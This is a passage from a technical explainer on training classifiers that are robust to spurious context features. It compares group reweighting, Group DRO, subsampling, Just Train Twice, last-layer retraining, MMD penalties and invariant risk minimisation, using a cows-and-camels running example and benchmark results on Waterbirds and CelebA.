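Weighting also has a statistical cost. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted images that would give an average of the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{950 \times 0.526^2 + 50 \times 10^2} = 190.$$

After weighting, the 1,000 photographs have an effective sample size of only 190, because 50 of them carry half of the total weight. Subsampling instead cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves 25 photographs in each group, or 100 in all. Weighting therefore looks better on this measure.

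If a group has no photographs, such as cows on sand, it has no usable weight because $P(y,a)$ is zero and the formula divides by it. Having only one photograph is almost as bad. With one cow on sand and 499 on grass, the sand photograph gets a weight of 238, and the effective sample size falls to about 17.

### Two benchmarks

Researchers have tested most of these methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the context feature is the celebrity's recorded gender. The CelebA counts in the table come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021).

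| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | Woman, not blond | 71,629 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | Man, not blond | 66,874 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | Woman, blond | 22,880 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | Man, blond | 1,387 |

The odds ratio between label and context is 359 in Waterbirds, almost the same as for the cows and camels, but only 15 in CelebA. A CelebA model that used gender alone would never predict "blond", because only 24 percent of the women are blond. Blond men are rare partly because blond hair is rare, so CelebA tests how a method handles a rare label as well as a misleading context.

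On these benchmarks, researchers usually give all four groups the same total weight, which also balances the labels. The effective sample size is then $16/\sum_g (1/n_g)$, where $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$. For Waterbirds, which has 4,795 images, this is 652, while subsampling leaves 224 images.

### When weights stop mattering

Weighted training minimises $\sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$. If a network can bring the loss on every training image close to zero, perhaps by memorising the mismatched ones, it nearly minimises this sum for any positive weights.

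The argument is exact for some linear models. When a straight boundary can separate the labels perfectly, logistic regression without regularisation converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which solves

$$\min_\theta \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\theta^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

with labels coded as +1 and −1. No weights appear in this problem. As Idrissi and colleagues point out, subsampling can still change the solution, because discarding an image removes its constraint.

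*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to make the groups equal in size can lower the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier. This happens if the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. The classifier's boundary depends on the most extreme images, and a large group will usually contain more of them than a small one.

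Weights have a lasting effect only if something stops the network from fitting every training image. Regularisation does this, for instance by adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ for large parameters. So does early stopping, which ends training before the network has memorised the exceptions.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, sets the weights during training according to how badly each group is doing. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to minimise the loss of the worst group:

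$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

Training only on the group with the highest current loss can be unstable. The algorithm therefore keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. When it sees an image from a group with loss $\ell_g$, it multiplies that group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell_g)$, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and scales the network's next update by the group's new weight. Suppose cows on sand have a loss of 1.0 and cows on grass have a loss of 0.1. With $\eta = 0.01$, the ratio of the sand weight to the grass weight grows by about 0.9 percent each time the algorithm has seen one image of each.

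The table gives worst-group test accuracy for a 50-layer network.

| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary (%) | Waterbirds, Group DRO (%) | CelebA, ordinary (%) | CelebA, Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Much stronger penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Without extra regularisation, Group DRO performed much like ordinary training on CelebA but scored 17 points higher on Waterbirds, although Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform similarly. Training stops after a finite number of steps, so the group weights may still influence which of many perfect fits the network reaches.

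Regularisation alone made performance worse. Under ordinary training with the stronger penalty, the network could no longer fit all the images, and it fit the rarest ones poorly. Its accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds *training* images was 35.7 percent, compared with 97.5 percent for Group DRO.

Small groups are also easier to overfit. Even with the stronger penalty, Group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant, so that the algorithm gives small groups more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 percent on CelebA.

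With all settings tuned, Group DRO reached 91.4 percent on Waterbirds and 88.9 percent on CelebA, compared with 88.0 and 83.3 percent for fixed weights that balance the groups. Fixed weights don't adjust for how hard each group is to learn, so accuracy on the harder groups remains lower. Some set of fixed weights is guaranteed to match Group DRO if the loss is convex, meaning that every local minimum is also a global one, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks. Even in the convex case, finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem.

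In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) combine a worst-group loss with a penalty on the network's internal features. In our example, the method would take the difference between the average features of cows on grass and cows on sand as the direction of the ground, and the difference between cows and camels on the same ground as the direction of the animal. The penalty discourages the last layer from using the ground direction and encourages it to use the animal direction. They report 91.2 percent on Waterbirds and 91.4 on CelebA. Their table lists Group DRO at 78.6 percent on Waterbirds, 13 points below its original result, so small differences between published scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

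### Discarding images

Idrissi and colleagues tested how much of this complexity was necessary. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each combination five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Subsampling the groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1 percent on Waterbirds and 85.6 percent on CelebA. Group DRO gave 87.1 and 86.9 percent, and these differences are within the margin of error.

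When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation, subsampling lost an average of 1.5 points across these two datasets and two text datasets, while weighted sampling lost 12 and Group DRO 10.3. Subsampling was also several times faster. On Waterbirds, it discards 95 percent of the training images, so its success may be due as much to the benchmark as to the method. Idrissi and colleagues also wonder whether the tasks are too easy.

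Weighted sampling with early stopping also resembles subsampling, because training can end before every image has been drawn. The best weighted model on Waterbirds stopped after as many draws as three passes through the training set. With equal draws from each group, training would have used each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times and left out about a third of the images of landbirds on land.

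Balancing only the class labels requires no context labels, but it doesn't remove the link between cows and grass. Subsampling to balance the labels gave 82.4 percent on Waterbirds, below the 85.5 percent for ordinary training, perhaps because it discards about 70 percent of the landbirds, including most of the 184 on water.

People also discard training images to save time, often without knowing the groups. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues tested how this affects context bias on ten datasets in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025). One common score measures an image's difficulty by how far a trained model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40 percent of the images.

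| How the subset was chosen | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.2 | 58.9 |
| Groups as equal as possible | 83.3 | 71.1 |
| Hardest images | 74.6 | 38.3 |
| Easiest images | 30.2 | 79.0 |

On Waterbirds, images in which the bird and background are mismatched tend to be hard to classify, so keeping the hardest images weakens the link between bird and background. Doing the same on CelebA was harmful. Hard images can also be mislabelled or very unusual, and hair colour seems easy to label inconsistently.

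Dharmasiri and colleagues separated the effect of difficulty from that of balance by building subsets with the same number of images from each group. In small subsets, choosing the hardest images within each group gave worst-group accuracy no better than choosing images at random, and often worse. Equal group sizes therefore don't guarantee a robust model, and a subset with less measured bias may be worse to train on.

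### Just Train Twice

Group labels for every training image are expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with a model's mistakes. Its method, JTT, trains an ordinary network for a limited number of passes and collects the training images that the network misclassifies. It then trains a second network, counting each of those images $\lambda$ times.

In the running example, a first model that used only the ground would misclassify exactly the 50 mismatched photographs. Setting $\lambda$ to 19 would then balance the groups, because the 25 photographs in each mismatched group would count as 25 × 19 = 475. If the first model trained for too long, it would memorise the 50 photographs, leaving no errors to upweight.

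JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7 percent on Waterbirds and 81.1 percent on CelebA, up from 72.6 and 47.2 percent with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5 percent of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1 percent of its mistakes. The published figures imply about 257 mistakes, more than half of them waterbirds on water, so the first model had trouble with the rarer label as well as with unusual backgrounds.

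Worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7 percent when Liu and colleagues removed those matching images from the set, but stayed at 86 percent when they replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group. JTT therefore seems to work by roughly balancing the groups, and it hardly matters which images the first model got wrong.

The method still needs some group labels to choose the length of the first training run, the regularisation and $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues chose these by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and 40.6 percent on CelebA. They did not need many labelled images, however. On Waterbirds, 119 were enough for 86.9 percent, although half as many gave only 76.0 percent.

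### Retraining the last layer

A network that misclassifies a cow on sand as a camel may still have detected the cow's horns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds and evaluating them on the test birds against a plain grey background.

| Training birds on their usual background (%) | Worst group, ordinary test images (%) | Worst group, grey background (%) |
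|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95 | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100 | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without any images of birds on mismatched backgrounds classified birds well when the background was removed. The layers that extract features had kept information about the bird, but the last layer gave the background too much weight.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps all of a network's layers fixed except the last, which it replaces. It fits a new linear classifier to held-out images with equal numbers from each group, and adds a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. DFR repeats the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averages the results. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9 percent on Waterbirds and 88.3 percent on CelebA.

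Held-out images work better than reused training images. This is probably because a network that has memorised the training images of cows on sand already separates them easily from camels, so reusing them does little to reduce the new layer's reliance on the ground. The held-out set can also include a group that was missing from training, which reweighting cannot add.

The networks in the table had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so they may already have learned to recognize birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained small networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit on top and a harder image below. When the digit always matched the label, the networks got every image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy if the lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but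 not if it was a car or truck. When the training data included a few mismatched images, a new last layer worked for cars and trucks too.

A network can also lose useful features before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, fit the new classifier to selected features from all layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

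The next table sets the four original results beside ordinary training in the same paper.

| Method | Group labels used to fit the model | Waterbirds, ordinary (%) | Waterbirds, method (%) | CelebA, ordinary (%) | CelebA, method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | All training images | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| Subsampled groups | All training images | 85.5 | 89.1 | 79.7 | 85.6 |
| JTT | None | 72.6 | 86.7 | 47.2 | 81.1 |
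| DFR | Validation images | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |

Results from ordinary training vary by 22 points on Waterbirds and 33 on CelebA, far more than results from the four methods. Much of a method's apparent gain therefore depends on how carefully the baseline was tuned.

### Stable learning

Stable learning is an attempt to do without context labels by making an image's features independent of one another. A network turns each image into numbers $f_1, \dots, f_m$, and the method looks for image weights that minimise

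$$\sum_{j<k} \text{Cov}_w(f_j, f_k)^2,$$

the squared covariances between pairs of features in the weighted data. Training alternates between updating these weights and updating the network on the weighted loss. Versions for deep networks also decorrelate nonlinear functions of the features, because two features can have zero covariance and still depend on each other.

If one feature shows the animal's shape perfectly and another shows the ground, the resulting weights are again 0.526 and 10, even though no one specified which feature was the context.

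Stable learning achieves much less when the shape clue is right only 90 percent of the time. Shape and ground then agree in 86 percent of the photographs, and weighting these by 0.58 and the rest by 3.57 makes the two features independent. But the weights depend only on shape and ground, so they can't change the share of cows among images with the same shape and ground. An animal with a camel-like shape on grass is still a cow with probability 0.68, so "cow" remains the best prediction. Stable learning can help a model that is too simple to fit such probabilities or that learns the animal slowly, but it doesn't change what a fully flexible model should predict from the same features.

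The method also removes correlations between useful features, such as horns and hooves, which appear together because both belong to cows. Weights that decorrelate hundreds of such pairs may leave a very small effective sample.

### Inferred groups and wrong group labels

Later methods still use mistakes to infer groups, and their success depends on how closely the first model follows the context. Let $\rho$ be the share of matching images and $\epsilon$ the chance that the model's answer differs from what the context suggests. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, show that the share of mismatched images among its mistakes is

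$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho$ = 0.95, this is 72 percent when $\epsilon$ = 0.02 but only 32 percent when $\epsilon$ = 0.1, so a somewhat less biased first model is much worse at detecting mismatched images.

Garg and colleagues sort each label's images into an easy and a hard branch by whether the model classified them correctly, and train a separate output for each branch. On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82 percent of the landbirds on water and 74 percent of the waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0 percent on Waterbirds and 86.1 percent on CelebA. The method used no group labels, even for choosing the settings. They acknowledge that it fails if mismatched images are easy to learn.

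Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, also use a first model's mistakes but take its uncertainty into account. The model estimates the evidence for each category, and these estimates determine how much each misclassified image counts when they retrain the classifier.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts images by how much closer their features are to the average for their own label than to that for the other label. It splits the training set at the median and penalises the network for behaving differently on the two halves. On Waterbirds, where 5 percent of the images are mismatched, mismatched images would make up only 10 percent of the lower half even if the split put all of them there. The method then refits the last layer on validation images with group labels, as DFR does, and reaches 93.1 percent.

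Most of that score may come from the last step, the refit. In a controlled comparison by Wang and colleagues, the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 78.9 to 90.3 percent when the split came from the network in training, and from 69.0 to 90.6 percent when it came from a separate, fixed network.

Recorded groups can also be wrong, and even a small error rate matters when the groups differ greatly in size. Suppose an annotator misreads the ground in a random 5 percent of the 1,000 photographs. The annotator correctly records about 24 of the 25 cows on sand, but also records about 24 of the 475 cows on grass as being on sand, so half of the recorded "cows on sand" are on grass. If we balance the recorded groups, cows actually on sand get only a quarter of the cows' total weight, and the ground still predicts the animal 75 percent of the time.

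Experiments suggest that the methods tolerate some error of this kind, though they don't establish how much. Sagawa and colleagues report that Group DRO can keep a high worst-group accuracy when the groups are imperfectly specified. JTT improved on ordinary training even though most of the misclassified examples it upweighted came from outside the worst group.

### When another context feature takes over

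Group labels can be accurate and still leave out a context feature. Suppose a fence also matches the animal 95 percent of the time, independently of the ground among cows and among camels, while the visible shape indicates the right animal 90 percent of the time. The best predictor for the original photographs then chooses the animal that at least two of the three clues indicate. Adding or removing the fence changes its answer only when shape and ground disagree, which happens in 14 percent of the photographs.

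Suppose we now balance the photographs so that the ground no longer predicts the animal. The fence is more reliable than the shape, so the best predictor uses only the fence. Its accuracy is 95 percent in each of the four groups defined by animal and ground, so the model appears to be free of context bias. But if neither the ground nor the fence were associated with the animal, its accuracy would be 50 percent, compared with 70 percent for the predictor for the original photographs.

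*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem, in which mitigating one shortcut "amplifies others". Its dataset, UrbanCars, links the type of car to the background, to a companion object, or to both. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained networks on a random 40 percent of each version. Worst-group accuracy was 44.8 percent with the background alone as the misleading feature, 52.0 with the object alone and 16.8 with both. Training on subsets with group sizes as equal as possible raised these figures to 64.0, 61.6 and 50.4. Two context features were thus harder to handle than one, but testing whether reliance shifts between them would require balancing one feature and measuring reliance on the other.

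Balancing the ground and the fence together would prevent the shift in our example, but we would expect only about one of the 500 cows to stand on sand without a fence, and the effective sample size would fall from 190 to about 36. With a third context feature of the same strength, the rarest combinations would probably be missing.

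## Invariance methods

Invariance methods add a penalty to the training loss, whereas balancing the groups changes how much each photograph counts. The penalty raises a model's loss for relying on the context, even where the context predicts the label. Some methods need the context feature recorded for every training image, and penalise predictions that depend on it. Others need only photographs from several sources, and penalise a model if its best classifier differs between sources.

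### Penalties on a recorded context feature

To penalise dependence on the ground, we have to measure how far a model's outputs on grass differ from its outputs on sand. The usual measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If the outputs have distribution $P$ on grass and $Q$ on sand, then

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{\omega \in \Omega}\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\omega] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\omega]\big).$$

Each function $\omega$ in the set $\Omega$ gives every possible output a score, and the MMD is the largest difference between the two distributions' average scores under any function in the set. With a suitable set, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In practice, programs compute the squared MMD from similarities between pairs of outputs. They add the average similarity within the grass photographs to the average similarity within the sand photographs, then subtract twice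 the average similarity between the two groups.

Veitch and colleagues define two penalties. The marginal penalty compares all the grass photographs with all the sand photographs. The conditional penalty makes this comparison separately for cows and for camels, then adds the two results. If a model answers only "cow" or "camel", each MMD is proportional to the difference between how often the model answers "cow" on grass and on sand. The table gives this difference for the 1,000 photographs. The last column applies the balancing weights.

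| Model | All animals | Cows only | Camels only | All animals, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the ground | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recognises every animal | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers "cow" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without weights, the marginal penalty is nearly as high for a perfect model as for one that ignores the animal. The conditional penalty doesn't have this problem. But neither penalty discourages a model from giving every photograph the same answer, so the ordinary loss has to prevent it.

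Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on text, using the language model BERT. In one experiment, they gave each clothing review a random yes-or-no feature and marked it by changing words such as "the" to "thexxxxx". They made the feature predictive of the review's score in training, then reversed it in each test review. The conditional penalty reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4 percent. The marginal penalty reduced it to 2.8 percent at best, and lowered accuracy when it was strong enough to work.

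The experiment in which the wrong penalty backfired used real features of the reviews. Veitch and colleagues trained a model to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag and ignore whether the review was positive, then tested it by swapping positive and negative adjectives. The marginal penalty was wrong for this task because the label causes the text. When the task was to predict "helpful" votes, which the text causes, the marginal penalty gave the more robust model.

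They also used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "not" often signal a contradiction. The conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy substantially, but the marginal one did not. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model predicted the same label for every pair, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

### Weights and a penalty together

The last column of the table suggests a combination: balance the data, then apply the marginal penalty. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, do this. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the network's internal features, $h$ for its last layer, $v$ for the recorded context and $u_i$ for the balancing weight of image $i$, their method minimises

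$$\sum_i u_i\,\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)), y_i\big) + \alpha\,\text{MMD}^2\big(\phi \mid v=0,\; \phi \mid v=1\big),$$

where the MMD also uses the weights. They assume that the label and the context both cause the image, that neither causes the other, and that every combination of the two occurs.

With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough. But the 1,000 photographs have an effective sample size of only 190 after weighting, so many models fit them about equally well. The penalty rules out the models that depend on the ground. Animal and ground are independent in the weighted data, so this doesn't exclude the best model.

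Makar and colleagues prove that keeping a linear model's MMD below $\tau$ limits its coefficient on the direction separating the two backgrounds to $\tau$ divided by the distance between their average images. They expect the largest benefit where the background fills most of the picture and differs sharply between groups. They also prove that if the features determine the label, changing the link between label and context can raise the loss by at most $2\tau$ above its value in the balanced world. Without weights, the penalty forces a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, as with the perfect model in the table.

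They tested this on chest X-rays, after removing many healthy women from the training data so that sex predicted pneumonia. The table gives the AUC for telling X-rays with pneumonia from healthy ones.

| Training | Same link with sex (%) | No link with sex (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71 | 62 |
| Weights only | 86 | 69 |
| Marginal penalty only | 75 | 70 |
| Conditional penalty only | 73 | 71 |
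| Weights and marginal penalty | 85 | 75 |

The combination did best on X-rays without the link, but its AUC still fell by 10 points, so the network still relied partly on sex. The ordinary network is a weak baseline, because its AUC on X-rays with the same link as the training data was only 71 percent. Given the proportions in the training data, a program using only each patient's sex would reach 86 percent. The comparison with weights alone is more informative, and adding the penalty to the weights gained 6 points. The combination also did best on a version of Waterbirds with gulls and warblers, especially when the test data was very different from the training data.

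The conditional penalty is correct under the same causal diagram, but it scores lower. Makar and colleagues suspect that small training batches make it unstable. A random batch of 64 from the 1,000 photographs would contain an average of 1.6 cows on sand, and one batch in five would have none.

A model can also overfit the penalty, so that its MMD is low on the training images but higher on new ones. Makar and colleagues therefore discard any model whose MMD on validation data differs significantly from zero, then choose the most accurate of the rest. This helps, but the test is easy to pass when the validation set is small.

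### How much independence guarantees

A model can pass an independence test and still change its answers when the ground changes, as in the example of the black and brown cows. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that independence conditions alone do not limit how often this happens.

If a model recognises half of the cows on each type of ground, changing the ground might alter its answer for every cow, for none or for any share in between, and the data would look the same.

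High accuracy, unlike independence, limits how often changing the ground can alter a model's answer. If the cows on the two grounds are otherwise alike and a model recognises 98 percent on each, changing the ground can alter its answer for at most 4 percent of cows, because each change requires a mistake on one ground or the other. The theorem is therefore most worrying for hard tasks and inaccurate models.

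Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an exactly invariant prediction can use only variables that the context doesn't affect. In a photograph, bright sand reflects light onto the animal, so strictly speaking every pixel may depend on the ground, which would leave only constant predictions. But the result doesn't rule out a model whose answer almost never changes with the context, which is enough for most purposes.

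### Invariant risk minimisation

All of these penalties require someone to identify and record the context feature. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed learning instead from differences between environments, which are parts of the data that differ in how strongly the label is linked to context.

Suppose photographs come from two countries, each with equal numbers of cows and camels. The ground matches the animal in 95 percent of images from one country and 80 percent from the other. The animal's visible shape indicates the right animal 90 percent of the time in both. If we pool equal numbers of images from each country, the ground matches in 87.5 percent of them. However we weight the countries, this share stays between 80 and 95 percent, so the ground remains a useful clue. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, minimising the loss in the worst environment (here, a country)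 amounts to choosing such weights.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the difference between the countries. It splits the model into a part $\Phi$ that extracts features and a classifier $w$ that turns them into a prediction, then solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every environment } e,$$

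where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. In other words, the same classifier has to be the best one in every environment. With the usual losses, this means that a given set of features must imply the same probability of a cow everywhere. A cow-like shape implies 90 percent in both countries. Grass implies 95 percent in one and 80 in the other, so no classifier based on the ground is best in both, and IRM rejects it.

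Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes IRM impractical for neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore introduced an approximation called IRMv1. It treats $\Phi$ as the whole model, multiplies its output by a number $w$, and penalises the model if moving $w$ away from 1 would lower the loss in any environment:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\rVert^2 \Big).$$

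For example, let $y$ be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(wf - y)^2$ for a model with output $f$. The derivative of the average loss at $w=1$ is the average of $f^2 - fy$. If a model outputs 0.75 on grass and −0.75 on sand, the derivative is −0.11 in the 95 percent country, where scaling the outputs up would lower the loss, and +0.11 in the 80 percent country, where scaling them down would lower it. If the model instead outputs 0.8 for cow-like shapes and −0.8 for camel-like ones, the derivative is zero in both countries.

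### Environments for web photographs

IRM needs environments in which the link between ground and animal varies while the link between shape and animal stays the same. Splitting a dataset at random fails because the link between ground and animal is the same in both halves. Splitting by country is more promising. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) suggests Ireland, where most photographed cows stand on grass, and India, where many stand in city streets. But the two countries also have different breeds, so the features that identify a cow could change too.

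Grouping images into environments by uploader, website, date or source dataset also has problems. A single uploader has distinctive habits, but a farmer who uploads only photos of cows provides no camels for comparison. A travel site and a livestock market probably show different scenes. Grouping by date separates seasons, when grass may be green or brown, but may not separate photographers' habits. Source datasets are easy to use because their labels already exist, but many of their builders used the same websites and filters.

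The environments also need similar shares of each label. If a cow-like shape is right 90 percent of the time, it implies a cow with probability 90 percent in a country where half the animals are cows, but 99 percent where 90 percent of them are. IRM would then discard even the shape. Balancing the labels within each environment avoids this. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations, as selection on a collider does.

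### A loophole in IRMv1

IRMv1 measures only whether rescaling the whole output by one factor would help. Kamath and colleagues found that a model can pass this test and still use the context. They studied a problem with two yes-or-no clues, like our shape and ground. Their solution outputs 0.956 in favour of the shape's animal when the clues agree and 0.294 when they conflict.

This model's derivative is exactly zero in both of our countries, because errors in its confidence on the two kinds of photograph cancel. The model still isn't invariant, since when the clues conflict, the shape is right 32 percent of the time in the 95 percent country and 69 percent in the other. Adding environments that differ only in the strength of the ground's link would not help, because the derivative is zero in all of them.

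The table gives the squared-error loss of three models. For comparison, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.50.

| Model | 95% matching | 80% matching | 50% matching | 5% matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on both countries | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| IRMv1 with a very strong penalty | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

IRMv1 selects the second row over the third because its loss is lower in the two training countries. The harm is limited here, since all three models predict the shape's animal, are right 90 percent of the time, and differ only in their confidence. In Kamath and colleagues' example, where 80 and 75 percent of the training cases matched, IRMv1 did worse than ordinary training once the share fell to 10 percent. Its loss was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted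 that a non-invariant model could have a penalty of zero, and left open whether the rest of the loss would rule out such a model.

IRMv1 can also fail by learning nothing. In Colored MNIST, the standard test, a network has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, so the best possible accuracy without colour is 75 percent. Colour matches the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a loss of 0.69 for one version of IRMv1, in both training and testing. This is $\ln 2$, the loss of a model that gives each label a probability of 50 percent for every image.

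### Too few environments

Two countries are enough to expose one context feature, but not always two. Suppose the ground matches the animal 95 percent of the time in country A and 80 percent in country B, while a fence matches it 80 percent of the time in A and 95 percent in B. Suppose also that the two clues are independent among cows and among camels. A third feature counts how many of the clues indicate a cow. When both do, the animal is a cow 98.7 percent of the time in either country. The count therefore passes IRM's test, although it contains nothing about the animal itself. It also has a lower cross-entropy loss than the shape, 0.21 compared with 0.33. Adding a third country where each clue matches the animal 80 percent of the time would expose the count, because the 98.7 percent would fall to 94.1 percent there.

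*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a general version of this for linear models. IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than dimensions of context. With fewer, its solution relies on the context, and some predictor that uses only the context has a lower training loss than the right one. Photographs vary in ground, light, distance, surrounding objects and much else, so we would need many environments. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem also requires the number of environments to grow with the size of the model. They call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

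For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the invariant one on nearly all the training data, but like an ordinary model in environments that differ enough from the training ones. If the link between context and label reverses in those environments, the predictor's accuracy is almost zero. This proves that the IRM penalty can't exclude such a model, but it doesn't prove that training would find one. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction depends on environments that hardly overlap, so the model can in effect memorise them.

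Kamath and colleagues also call IRM "extremely fragile to sampling". With 500 photographs from each country, the accuracy of predictions based on shape will typically differ between countries by a percentage point or two by chance, so a strict test would reject shape as well as ground.

### Large networks and similar environments

The penalty in IRMv1 has the same weakness as image weights: it stops mattering when a network fits every training image. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the penalty in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ measures how quickly the derivative can change. A network that uses the ground and memorises the exceptions therefore has a penalty close to zero. In their experiments on Colored MNIST, the penalty approached zero late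 in training while test results remained poor.

Yoshida and Slavakis proposed a repair in May 2025, based on extrapolating beyond the environments in the data. A mix with weights of 3 on the country with 80 percent matching images and −2 on the country with 95 percent has 3 × 80 − 2 × 95 = 50 percent matching images, a share that no mix with positive weights could reach. For the IRMv1 penalty, they square the derivative for each image before averaging, so that the penalty for a mix is the same weighted sum of the environments' penalties. One version of their method uses the allowed mix with the highest penalty, and the other adds the variance of the penalty across environments.

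The table gives test accuracy for a small image network. PACS and VLCS combine pictures from several sources.

| Method | Colored MNIST (%) | PACS (%) | VLCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.9 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| Highest-penalty version | 66.8 | 72.7 | 59.0 |
| Variance version | 68.1 | 75.9 | 58.4 |

The repair brings a modest gain on Colored MNIST, but on PACS and VLCS the differences are mostly within the variation between runs. It also doesn't deal with complete memorisation, because when the loss on every training image is close to zero, so is each image's derivative, and the new penalties disappear too.

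No invariance penalty can remove a context link that is equally strong in every environment. If photographers in both countries photograph 95 percent of their cows on grass, grass implies the same probability of a cow in each country and passes every test of invariance. The habits that nearly all photographers share are therefore the hardest to remove with IRM, as well as the hardest to find by comparing datasets.

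In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (June 2026), Zhou, Li and colleagues turn this into a measure of environment diversity, $\gamma$. They take each context feature's average value, given the features that truly identify the label, and find the range of this average across environments. In the simplest case, $\gamma$ is the largest of these ranges. If we code matching ground as +1 and mismatched ground as −1, the average is 0.9 in the 95 percent country and 0.6 in the 80 percent country, so $\gamma$ is 0.3.

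Zhou and colleagues assume normally distributed features and environments that differ only in how the label shifts the context. If those shifts are identical everywhere, no amount of data can identify the right features. Otherwise, the number of images needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

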